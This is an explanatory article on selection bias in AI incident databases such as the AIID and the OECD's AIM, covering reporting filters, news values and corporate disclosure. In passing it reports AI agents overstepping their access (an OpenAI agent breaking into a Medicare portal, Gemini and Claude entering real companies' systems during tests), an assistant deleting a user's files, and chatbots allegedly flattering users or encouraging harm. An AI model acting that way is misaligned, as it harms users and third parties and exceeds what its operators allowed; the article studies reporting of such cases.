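# Selection bias toward clear-cut harms in AI incident databases

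## AI incident databases and the cases they record

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Engineers, regulators and researchers use them to learn what has gone wrong and avoid repeating it, much as their counterparts in aviation use accident records. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit organisation, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on economic policy.

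Both repositories rely mainly on news reports. They record an event only if someone notices it, connects it with an AI system and publishes an account that meets the repository's rules. Clear-cut harms meet these conditions more easily than borderline conduct does. In a clear-cut harm, the occurrence, the AI system's part in it and the harm are all easy to establish. Borderline conduct is AI behaviour about which informed people could disagree. There is therefore good reason to expect the records to lean towards clear-cut harms. How far they lean is harder to determine, and it affects anyone who uses incident counts as a guide to how AI systems behave.

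### Who collects the records, and how

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID) and takes submissions from anyone. Its site asks people to submit an event even when they doubt that it qualifies, and human editors then decide what to do with each submission. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, most of them news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Sean McGregor, one of the paper's co-authors, is the AIID's executive director. Correspondence with contributors indicated that most of them read an article about an incident and send it in, while some also run keyword alerts or use translation software to cover stories in other languages.

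A few people do much of this work. The site's leaderboard credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 3,336 contributed reports, more than half of the total that Mengesha and colleagues give. His choices about what to look into therefore shape what the database contains, as he points out. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explained that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election media there had led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warned readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country.

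AIM collects cases automatically. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD acknowledges that the results are probably only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide.

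In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a report is one source document, and an incident ID is the editors' short account of one event, to which they may attach many reports. Under the rules in Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, a second newspaper's story or a later lawsuit about the same event adds a report, not a new incident. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why many titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

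An AIM record is a cluster of news articles with a title, summary and classification written by a language model. Some clusters concern a pattern or trend rather than a single event, and Mengesha and colleagues call these composite narratives. When they searched AIM for US cases in 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found 77 matching records, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composite narratives and duplicates.

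Earlier in 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early November, incident numbers on the AIID's front page had reached 1814, though the number of live records may be somewhat lower because editors retire an ID when they merge duplicates. At the start of December, AIM held about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined, some 630 more than three weeks before. That is about 29 new records a day, compared with roughly two a day in the AIID since August. Much of the gap exists because AIM uses software, which can file far more stories than the AIID's handful of editors can. AIM also admits a wider range of material.

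### Incidents, issues and hazards

Atherton and McGregor define an AI incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a meaningful part. In a near harm, something outside the AI system stopped a chain of events that could easily have caused harm. An AI issue is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or an ordinary product error, unless concrete harm follows.

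The OECD's definition of an AI incident is narrower in one respect, because it requires that harm actually result. It defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to a listed harm. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal protections for labour and intellectual property, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

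The two databases can therefore label the same event differently. When security staff stopped AI-driven cyberattacks on two Greek ministries, AIM's software filed the case as a hazard because no harm had followed. Under the AIID's rules, it could count as a near harm, and so as an incident. AIM's hazards also include statements about the future, such as Elon Musk's warning that AI might lead to human extinction and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over fifteen years. AIM's combined total therefore includes predictions as well as injuries.

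### What a count leaves out

Selection bias arises when the cases that reach a collection differ systematically from those that do not. For example, suppose a restaurant keeps a complaints book. Ten diners find a hair in their soup, and all ten report it. Fifty others fall ill from the fish, but a virus going round could explain their symptoms just as well, and only one of them complains. The book now lists ten hairs and one illness, so a reader would conclude that hairs are the kitchen's main problem, although illness was five times as common and much worse.

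The base rate is the frequency of a kind of event per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone recorded it. Here it is 50 illnesses in 10,000 meals, or one in 200. Nobody can calculate it from the book alone, because the book doesn't show the exposure (the number of meals served) or the inclusion probability (the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in the book), which was 2% for illness and 100% for hairs. If complaints double the following year, the kitchen may be dirtier, the restaurant may be busier, or customers may be quicker to complain.

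Incident counts for AI can be misread in the same way. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, citing AIID figures in which reports of incidents rose by 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024 and had already passed the 2024 total in the first ten months of 2025. On AIM's front page, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true, because the first is based on a count of records and the second on a comparison with the volume of news. Neither accounts for how often people used AI systems. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more careful, sorting AIM's data into 14 themes and describing the changes as shifts in media coverage.

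### Four ways a case can be unclear

The AI Incident Database introduces the idea of an incident with three examples: a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a face recognition system that causes the arrest of an innocent person. As described, each has an obvious event, an AI cause and a victim, but many other cases lack one of these.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the alleged incident happened. Atherton's list of additions from summer 2026 includes an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. Applicants cannot tell from a rejection letter whether they were scored.

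In other cases, it is clear what happened but not what part the AI system played. The same list includes a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, allegedly in part because of TruDi, an AI-enabled surgical navigation system. Surgery can go wrong without AI, so the stroke alone does not show what TruDi contributed.

Whether an incident caused harm can also be open to question. In one case listed by the OECD, Anthropic's AI assistant Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus during a routine editing task. The files belonged to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and turned out to be recoverable. AIM classifies the deletion as a harm that had already occurred, but another reader might see it as a temporary inconvenience that showed the need for backups.

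Lastly, people may agree on the facts and the effects and still disagree about whether anyone did wrong. The airline Qantas planned to cut 850 corporate jobs in Australia as it outsourced work to the consulting firm Accenture and brought AI into its operations. AIM's software labelled this an incident on the ground that the cuts violated labour rights. Unions and politicians criticised the plan, but plenty of people would regard job cuts of this kind as a legitimate business decision, however painful. (How much of the loss to put down to AI, and how much to outsourcing, is a further question. Real cases often raise more than one doubt at once.)

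The severity of a harm does not determine how clear-cut it is. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, reportedly after failing to detect the glass. The damage was slight, and there is little doubt about what happened or which machine caused it. Atherton also lists a fatal Tesla crash at a home in Texas. The death is certain, but the case for an AI role starts from the driver's reported statement that the car's driver-assistance mode was on.

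A reader who wants to prevent deaths loses little if a database omits only trivial events, but a database that omits events because their causes are hard to establish may be missing deaths and serious injuries.

Severity can also make an unclear case more likely to be recorded, because a death gives relatives, lawyers and reporters a reason to look for its cause. Incident 1814 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who died after ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, allegedly guided her through reducing her seizure medication. The New York Times covered her story at length. If the same advice had been suspected of causing only a week of poor sleep, a reporter probably would not have covered it. The AIID does contain disputed cases, but cases that are both disputed and mild are probably the most likely to be missing.

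### From event to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters, through which an event must pass in order:

1. Detection: the harm occurs, and people are able to detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises the harm as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
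5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of what belongs in it.

Different kinds of doubt tend to exclude cases at different stages. An applicant who never learns of a secret score has nothing to report, so the case is lost at detection. If a hospital blames a stroke on the ordinary risks of surgery, the case is lost at attribution. Doubts about harm or wrongdoing can exclude a case at the reporting stage, where someone must judge whether it is newsworthy, or at the scope stage, where an editor or a language model applies a definition of an incident.

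Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases multiply, so small disadvantages at each filter quickly reduce an event's chance of being recorded. In a hypothetical case with six filters, an event with a 90% chance of passing each one is recorded about 53% of the time, while an event with a 50% chance at each is recorded less than 2% of the time.

The harms that Mengesha and colleagues put at the favoured end are sudden, dramatic, novel and unmistakably caused by AI, and they affect articulate, well-resourced, English-speaking people. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media until the company issues a statement, and a fatal self-driving car collision that a regulator investigates. Cases in the middle, such as claims of algorithmic bias that surface through litigation, meet resistance at attribution or disclosure. Slow, diffuse harms to marginalised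 or remote populations are at the other end. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to bring a claim, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

This account is plausible, and it comes from a group that includes the head of one of the databases concerned. But Mengesha and colleagues support it with reasoning rather than measurement. They attach no probabilities to the three levels and do not follow a sample of known events to see which became records. The viral chatbot also differs from the credit-scoring model in more than how clear the AI system's part is. The two cases differ in drama, language, the wealth of the victims and press attention, and any of these might account for most of the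 difference in how likely each is to be recorded. Isolating the effect of ambiguity would require events that match in severity, place and type of victim and differ only in how easy it is to establish what happened and why.

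## How an event is recognised, attributed and reported

In one hypothetical case, a self-driving taxi turns across a cyclist's path at a junction, knocks her over and sprains her wrist. In another, a man spends most evenings talking to a chatbot about leaving his job and putting his savings into a café. The chatbot lists the risks at first, but over four months its replies grow warmer, until it tells him he would regret not trying. He resigns, the café fails and he loses $60,000. He has lost far more than the cyclist, but her accident is much more likely to reach an incident database.

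### From occurrence to first report

Everyone at the junction knows that a collision has happened. The cyclist can give the time and place, bystanders may have filmed it, and the car's cameras and sensors recorded the seconds before it. Police, paramedics and an insurer may each add a document. The man with the café can't identify a moment when the harm happened. Most of the chatbot's replies look harmless on their own, and he may still think they were good advice after the café has closed.

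Only the man and the company hold evidence about the chatbot. He can delete his copy, and the company has little reason to look at its own. Reading the evidence also takes time. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the suicides behind recent lawsuits against chatbot makers, the person had often exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot.

The next question is what caused the harm. Nobody was driving the robotaxi, so its software is the obvious candidate. The cyclist might have jumped a red light, but the car's logs can help settle who was at fault. To blame the chatbot, the man would have to show that he would otherwise have kept his job. He may have wanted a café for years, and his brother may have been urging him on too. The transcript records what the chatbot wrote, but not what he would have done without it. A better test would compare many users to see whether the chatbot becomes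 more agreeable in long conversations and whether people then take bigger risks. Only the company has the conversations needed to do this.

Outside researchers have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots mishandle conversations about self-harm, but found no public source with complete data. They had to use figures that OpenAI chose to publish in October 2025 and assume that other companies' chatbots were similar. Those figures included an estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By contrast, they say, analysts studying road accidents can read the harm directly from official crash filings.

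The robotaxi's operator may have a legal duty to report the collision, and a local journalist can write about it the same day from police and witness accounts. A serious crash may also lead to a public investigation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, largely thanks to reports that regulators had published. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) have no such reports. The café case will be reported only if the man decides to report it himself.

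### What each reporter gains and risks

His decision can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that others accept that an AI system caused a real harm. Let *G* be what he gains if they do, *L* what he loses if they don't, and *C* the cost of speaking up in either case. Reporting is worthwhile when

*pG* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Doubt about the cause or the harm lowers *p*, which makes the left side smaller and the right side larger. Suppose the man could recover his $60,000 in court, his own lawyer would cost $12,000, and he would owe another $15,000 if he lost. He can expect to come out $40,500 ahead if his chance of success is 90%, but to lose $12,000 if it is 20%. He needs at least a 36% chance to break even.

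A more serious harm can make a lawsuit worthwhile even when the chance of winning is low. If a family could win $1.5 million over a death, a 7% chance of winning would be enough to justify suing, even if the costs were four times as high. (All these figures are invented.) This helps explain why the Seattle epilepsy case was reported despite doubts about its cause.

Most affected users never consider a lawsuit. The man could complain to the company or post about his experience, and might get an apology or warn somebody else. But he would have to publish private conversations and admit that he had risked his savings because a chatbot encouraged him, whereas the cyclist has nothing to be embarrassed about. Companies may also do little for users who complain. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that companies respond more fully to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft, for example,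 wrote a blog post after one of its systems harmed users, but opened an inquiry after another harmed an organisation.

Litigants can win compensation and may be able to force a company to hand over its records, but they need money, patience and a harm that the law recognises as theirs. Victims of discrimination or privacy breaches can often bring a claim. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that damage to public debate or to democracy, however, rarely gives an individual grounds to sue. Even a successful claim can leave the cause of the harm in doubt, because a settlement usually ends a case before a court has ruled on causation. In January 2026, for example, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health harms among teenagers.

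Developers and deployers often have the best evidence of a failure but the least to gain from publishing it. A company loses little by admitting an obvious failure and may earn some credit for candour, but announcing a doubtful one may create the news story and give future litigants evidence. By March 2025, AIID editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged only five of them to be official statements a company had made on its own initiative. The five included Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that had published racist tweets, and a security robot company's report on a collision with a toddler. In each case, the company could hardly have denied the incident. Five statements are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the expectation that companies speak up when there is least doubt about what happened.

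Regulators have good reason to investigate a crash on a public road, because it falls within an agency's remit and a finding may prevent another crash. A doubtful case could take up months of staff time, end without a finding and provoke a legal challenge from the company. The man with the café might struggle to find an agency whose job covers his complaint.

Researchers gain publications from reporting AI failures, and they can detect failures that no single victim could see. Richards and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that made far more errors in hospital use than its developer had advertised. A patient whose sepsis it missed could not know that the error was part of a pattern. Even so, the developer's spokesperson shifted part of the blame to the hospitals by replying that customers could adjust the model to their own practice.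 Researchers who make such claims risk their reputations if the evidence proves unsound, and they often need data that only the company can provide.

### The volunteers who submit reports

The volunteers who send articles to the AIID run much smaller risks, because they pass on what somebody else has already published. They give up some time and receive a little credit. Sean McGregor's founding paper for the database, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that the database credits each new incident to the person who first submitted a report of it. Because volunteers risk little by submitting a doubtful case, they could in principle make up for the caution of companies and victims, but most submit what they happen to read, so they rarely find a case that nobody has written about.

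Submitters are also few. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted only one, and that the most active were current or former AIID editors. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of incidents. In June 2026, eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) listed Atherton with 825 incidents, followed by anonymous contributors with 157. The group is growing slowly, from the 96 named submitters thanked in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) to the 123 that Mengesha and colleagues counted.

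With so few people involved, the number of reports attached to an incident is a poor guide to how much attention it received. McGregor expected incidents with more reports to be more damaging or sensational. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of an incident's reports. One such submitter described stopping the search when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out.

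This concentration need not favour clear-cut harms, because an editor with an interest in a subject can add contested cases that a casual reader would never have sent, as Atherton did by searching the Kosovo press. Seven AIID incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that uses sound recordings to locate gunfire. In one, its recordings helped keep a man in jail for nearly a year before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. Richards and colleagues suspect that the database contains so many police cases partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

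### Two late disclosures in 2026

If doubt makes companies reluctant to speak publicly, we would expect them to be slowest to disclose events whose harm is open to dispute. Two cases from 2026 allow a limited test of this prediction.

The first concerns an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for public tip-offs.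 Staff read the message the following afternoon and began to investigate.

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the agency, and had known about the breach for at least 29 of them. OpenAI says it had not detected the breach in the earlier weeks, so on its account only the later weeks were a delay in reporting. The public learned of the breach on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days later.

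The harm was uncertain. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). His remark suggests that OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more. That may have been ordinary caution, but it also delayed the embarrassment. The released messages show that Australian government staff were also concerned about timing, and worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

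Google had a reason for not announcing its incident at all. In May 2026 a security firm called Irregular was testing Google's Gemini model on a task involving a fictional company, and had mistakenly left it with internet access. Gemini guessed a password and entered the systems of a real company with the same name. It also got into two other companies using login details it had found online. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the AI developers in late July and that Google confirmed the intrusions about seven weeks later, in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

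Google did not think the intrusions required public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It reasoned that its safety checks had worked as intended, because Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Google also said the three companies had suffered no harm and had been told what happened (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). A company could not have made these arguments if its model had wiped a customer's files.

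OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed breaches from Irregular's tests. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Claude had not stopped when it recognised that it was inside real companies' systems. Of these two developers, the one with the better case for "no harm" was slower to disclose, as the inequality would predict. Meta is a partial counterexample because it had a defence and still disclosed its breach. It insisted that the model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

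Two cases cannot show how often AI companies delay or stay silent. Both became public, and nobody outside the companies can count the events that did not. Companies can also have good reasons to wait, since announcing a security flaw before the owner has fixed it may help attackers. It is unclear from the public accounts whether OpenAI and Google were more worried about lawsuits, unsure of the facts or slow. An intrusion also leaves traces on the victim's computers, which a third party can examine, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually leaves traces only in the user's account and on the company's servers.

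### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks in company filings into 24 types. They then checked whether the types matched, which they could do for the 1,901 incidents where a company had filings from both before and after the event.

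In half of these incidents (950), the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. They had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. The gap was still 52 percentage points among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, so differences in how much companies disclose don't fully explain it.

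The filings are also relevant to the contrast between the robotaxi and the café. Tesla had long disclosed that its driver-assistance features might be involved in accidents, so it had warned investors of the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose the risk that people would rely too heavily on their chatbots.

None of this proves concealment. Securities law asks companies about risks to investors, and one misleading answer from a chatbot makes no difference to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet. The results also depend on how strictly the researchers matched incidents with risks. When they counted any mention of any AI harm as disclosure, the undisclosed share fell from 50% to 26%. Companies have also become more forthcoming, with the undisclosed share under the original method falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first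 half of 2026.

The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It also starts from incidents that had already reached a database, so it cannot show how many never did. Social system harms differ from system failures in who suffers and who can sue, as well as in how easily anyone can establish the cause, so the gap between 67% and 2% does not measure ambiguity alone. Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. If so, doubt about the cause matters partly because it makes a costly claim less likely.

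### Who gains from publicising doubtful cases

Professional bodies and campaign groups, by contrast, have an incentive to report dangers, because they exist partly to warn of them, and they can do so without proving that a particular person came to harm. Mengesha and colleagues ran their search for chatbot self-harm cases on the AIID as well as on AIM, and found 12 matching records for 2025. Six concerned individual people. The other six had no individual victim whose case anyone could examine. Three of these were safety tests in which testers had drawn harmful replies out of a chatbot, and three were composite narratives, one of them based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.

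Advocates can also keep attention on a case when the evidence is thin. In 2023, parents and students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported that somebody had circulated AI-generated nude images of girls at the school. Some people said they had seen the images in private chats, but police had not recovered any. Parents organised meetings, and one student started a charity and lobbied lawmakers in Washington. Richards and colleagues found 21 reports of responses to the incident in the AIID. The case was included despite the shortage of physical evidence because many people had a strong reason to speak about it and a cause that it fit.

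Rival companies also have a motive to publicise an incident, since a competitor's embarrassment may win them customers, but they have reason to stay quiet too. Irregular's tests led to breaches by models from four of the leading developers, so any of the four that had publicly attacked another would soon have faced questions about its own models.

These pressures bring some borderline conduct into the databases, especially when a case illustrates a danger that people are already campaigning about, such as deepfakes or teenage suicides linked to chatbots. A man who blames a chatbot for his failed café has no such campaign to join, so his case is unlikely to become public unless he tells the story himself.

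## Which AI failures become news

If the man with the failed café emailed his story to a newspaper, a reporter checking it would have to read four months of conversations, find out whether the café could have succeeded, and put the allegation to a company that would probably deny it. Checking the robotaxi collision would take little more than a call to the police. Stories that take a lot of resources to pursue are less likely to be published, according to research reviewed in *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016).

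### What makes an event newsworthy

News values are the qualities that lead editors to choose one event over another. Much of the field goes back to Galtung and Ruge (1965). *The Structure of Foreign News* compared following world events to turning the dial of a radio, where a listener can't take in every station and stops at strong, clear signals. The paper proposed twelve factors, some of which concern who is involved and where, such as famous people, powerful countries and cultures close to the reader's own. Four others matter more for unclear AI cases. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one edition of a newspaper and the next, if it has one obvious meaning, if it is rare or unexpected, and if a reporter can present it as the act of a particular person or group.

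Some invented pairs of cases show how these preferences might apply to AI. Within each pair, the harm is the same.

Sudden failures are more likely to become news than gradual ones. If fraud-detection software wrongly stops payments to 600 families overnight, there is a queue outside the benefits office by morning, and the local paper has a story for the next day. If the software instead wrongly stops payments to 50 families a month for a year, the total is the same, but no single day stands out, and officials can argue that 50 mistakes a month is normal for a system of that size. Galtung and Ruge gave the example of a dam, whose construction goes unnoticed for years until the press covers its inauguration.

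AI failures are easier to report when the error and its role in the harm are clear. For example, two patients might each spend a week in hospital after a chatbot advises them on a dose. A pharmacy's chatbot told the first to take ten times the dose printed on the box. Another chatbot suggested that the second take slightly more than the printed dose, which some doctors would have prescribed and others would not, and she also had an infection at the time. An editor can fit the tenfold overdose into a headline, but an accurate headline about the second patient would have to say that the chatbot "may have" contributed, and readers might wonder why the story was published.

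Whether an AI failure surprises people depends on what they expect from the machine. A pupil may fail her exam because a homework app insulted her essay and she gave up, or because it praised every weak essay she wrote and she stopped revising. Parents expect an app to be encouraging, so the insult is much more likely to surprise them and make the news.

Suppose a recruiter's software rejects a 58-year-old woman and emails her that her age was the reason. Suppose also that software at several other companies marks older applicants down by a point or two, so one of them misses a job she would otherwise have got, but nobody, including her, can tell which applicant it was. The first case is easier to report because, as Galtung and Ruge pointed out, one interview can be enough for a story about a person, whereas a story about a social structure takes many interviews and a good deal of data.

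Galtung and Ruge also supposed that an event could make up for weakness in one factor with strength in another. If each factor is either present or absent, and an event needs six of the twelve to become news, 924 different combinations of six would qualify. An ambiguous event can therefore still become news if it is deadly or involves somebody famous. This also implies that events in distant countries have to be clearer than events nearby. An American newspaper might cover an ambiguous chatbot incident in California but not an equally ambiguous one in Kosovo.

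### Do editors really prefer clear stories?

Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that they had proposed these factors without proving them. They analysed 1,262 cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus from four Norwegian newspapers to test how the factors combine, for example whether reports from culturally distant countries concentrate more on leaders. They had no independent record of events in those countries, so they could not tell whether the newspapers had left out the ambiguous ones.

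*International News*, a later critique in the Journal of Peace Research, argued that most attempts to test the theory were unsatisfactory and that tests of how the factors combine had neglected data from outside the media. It added that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. Whenever an unclear event does make the news, a defender of the theory can point to one of the other eleven factors.

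In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001), both former journalists, tested the factors on ordinary news, using 1,276 stories that had led the news pages of the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph in March 1999. They identified unambiguity most often, in 589 stories (46%), but left it out of their revised list of news values. Journalists learn to open a story with a clear angle even when the subject is complicated, and Harcup and O'Neill found unambiguous stories about matters as contested as NATO's bombing of Serbia. They could not tell whether the clarity came from the event or from the writing.

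Their doubt also applies to incident databases. Suppose a hospital reports that scheduling software may have contributed to a patient's delayed scan. A news agency shortens this to a delay linked to AI, and a newspaper calls it an AI blunder in its headline. A database editor who reads only the newspaper will see a clear-cut harm. Galtung and Ruge expected this kind of distortion at every step from event to reader, as each person emphasized whatever made the story newsworthy. A database full of clear-cut records therefore does not prove that journalists passed over the unclear cases, since some of those cases may have been recorded as clear ones.

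When Harcup and O'Neill repeated the exercise with 711 leading stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014, they used their own list of news values, which no longer included unambiguity. Bad news was the most common, appearing in 62% of stories, followed by surprise in 49%. About 30% concerned powerful people or institutions, a category they then widened to include large corporations. By these criteria, a strange reply from a famous company's chatbot is more newsworthy than the same reply from an unknown company's product. However, both of their studies covered only published stories, so they don't show what editors rejected.

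### How far news coverage departs from events

Causes of death allow a better test, because governments count deaths whether or not newspapers report them. *Charting Death* quotes a 1979 study in which Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared how often news reports mentioned each cause of death with how many people died of it. Diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide did, yet there were about three times as many articles about homicide. Per death, homicide therefore received roughly 3,000 times as many articles as disease. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

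More recent work has found a similar pattern. Our World in Data, a research publisher, compared US deaths in 2023 with news coverage. According to FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News all reported more heavily on homicide and drug overdoses than on cancer and heart disease. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, describes a newer study by Calvin Isch of the University of Pennsylvania. He found that homicide and terrorism overshadowed chronic diseases in the news, even though chronic diseases account for 70% of American deaths.

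The public's estimates are biased in a similar direction. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) reported experiments in which people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Someone who learns about AI failures from an incident database could easily make the same mistake.

The studies of mortality show that news can badly misrepresent how often things happen even when nobody disputes the facts. But none of this evidence demonstrates a bias against ambiguity. A death from lung cancer is usually no harder to establish than a murder, and may be easier. The murder differs in that it is unusual and sudden, and somebody did it.

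Sociologists have examined the same problem with protests, because many of them use newspapers to count demonstrations, strikes and riots. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004) reviewed their findings in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*. Newspapers covered close to half of all events in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, but a much smaller share in Washington and Minsk. Large, violent and nearby protests were the most likely to be covered. Police, counterdemonstrators and sound equipment also affected the chance of coverage.

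Myers and Caniglia (2004) found a similar pattern in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, a study of civil disorders in the United States in 1968 and 1969. The New York Times and the Washington Post together covered fewer than half of them, and their choices depended on how intense a disorder was, how far away it happened and how big the city was. The true share was probably even lower, because Myers and Caniglia compiled their list from newspapers across the country and would have missed any disorder that no newspaper covered.

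Earl and colleagues point out that even 5% of events would make a good sample if they were representative. A skewed sample does not always ruin an analysis either. Their review describes a study of coups and collective violence in 30 African countries whose researchers had expected serious selection bias. Once they allowed for differences in how their sources classified events, the remaining bias had no effect on their estimates. This should reassure people studying the causes of coups more than people counting them.

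If the bias stayed the same over time, a rise in coverage would at least suggest a rise in events, but the evidence conflicts on whether it does. Researchers found that the biases in national newspapers' coverage of protests in Washington hardly changed between 1982 and 1991. But in local newspapers in Madison, the sources of bias shifted between 1993 and 1996, a short time compared with the history of most incident databases.

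The protest studies mostly measure the effects of severity (size and violence) and access (distance and the location of reporters). They offer little evidence about ambiguity, because people seldom dispute that a march took place, even if organisers and police disagree about its size. Marches also happen on a particular day, so these studies can't show how the press treats a harm that builds up slowly. The argument that journalists pass over AI failures that are hard to establish rests mainly on the effort of checking them and the difficulty of telling them as stories. It is a good argument, but nobody in this literature has quantified it.

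### AI incidents as a share of the news

The OECD's work on its monitor, AIM, is the nearest equivalent for AI. The 14 themes in the OECD's February 2026 paper on media trends include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. According to the paper, some themes received a growing share of coverage, some received a shrinking share, and others came and went.

These patterns concern proportions, and a category's share of incidents can fall while its count rises. If a monitor records 40 privacy incidents out of 400 one year and 60 out of 1,000 the next, privacy's share falls from 10% to 6% even though the number of privacy incidents rises by half. A surge in deepfakes could cause this without any change in how companies handle personal data. Coverage that comes and goes is just as hard to interpret, because the harm itself may come in waves, or elections, trials and parliamentary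 hearings may prompt editors to return to it.

On the front page of its incident monitor, AIM, the OECD describes incidents as a falling share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation on the monitor at the AAAI conference, instead reports a stable share and a rising number of incidents. The two statements may simply cover different periods.

The share of AI news that covers incidents depends on how much other AI news there is, such as stories about product launches, share prices and new data centres. In a year of heavy investment, that share could fall even as incidents became more frequent. After a market crash, it could rise because reporters had fewer launches to write about.

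### Why attention changes when behaviour does not

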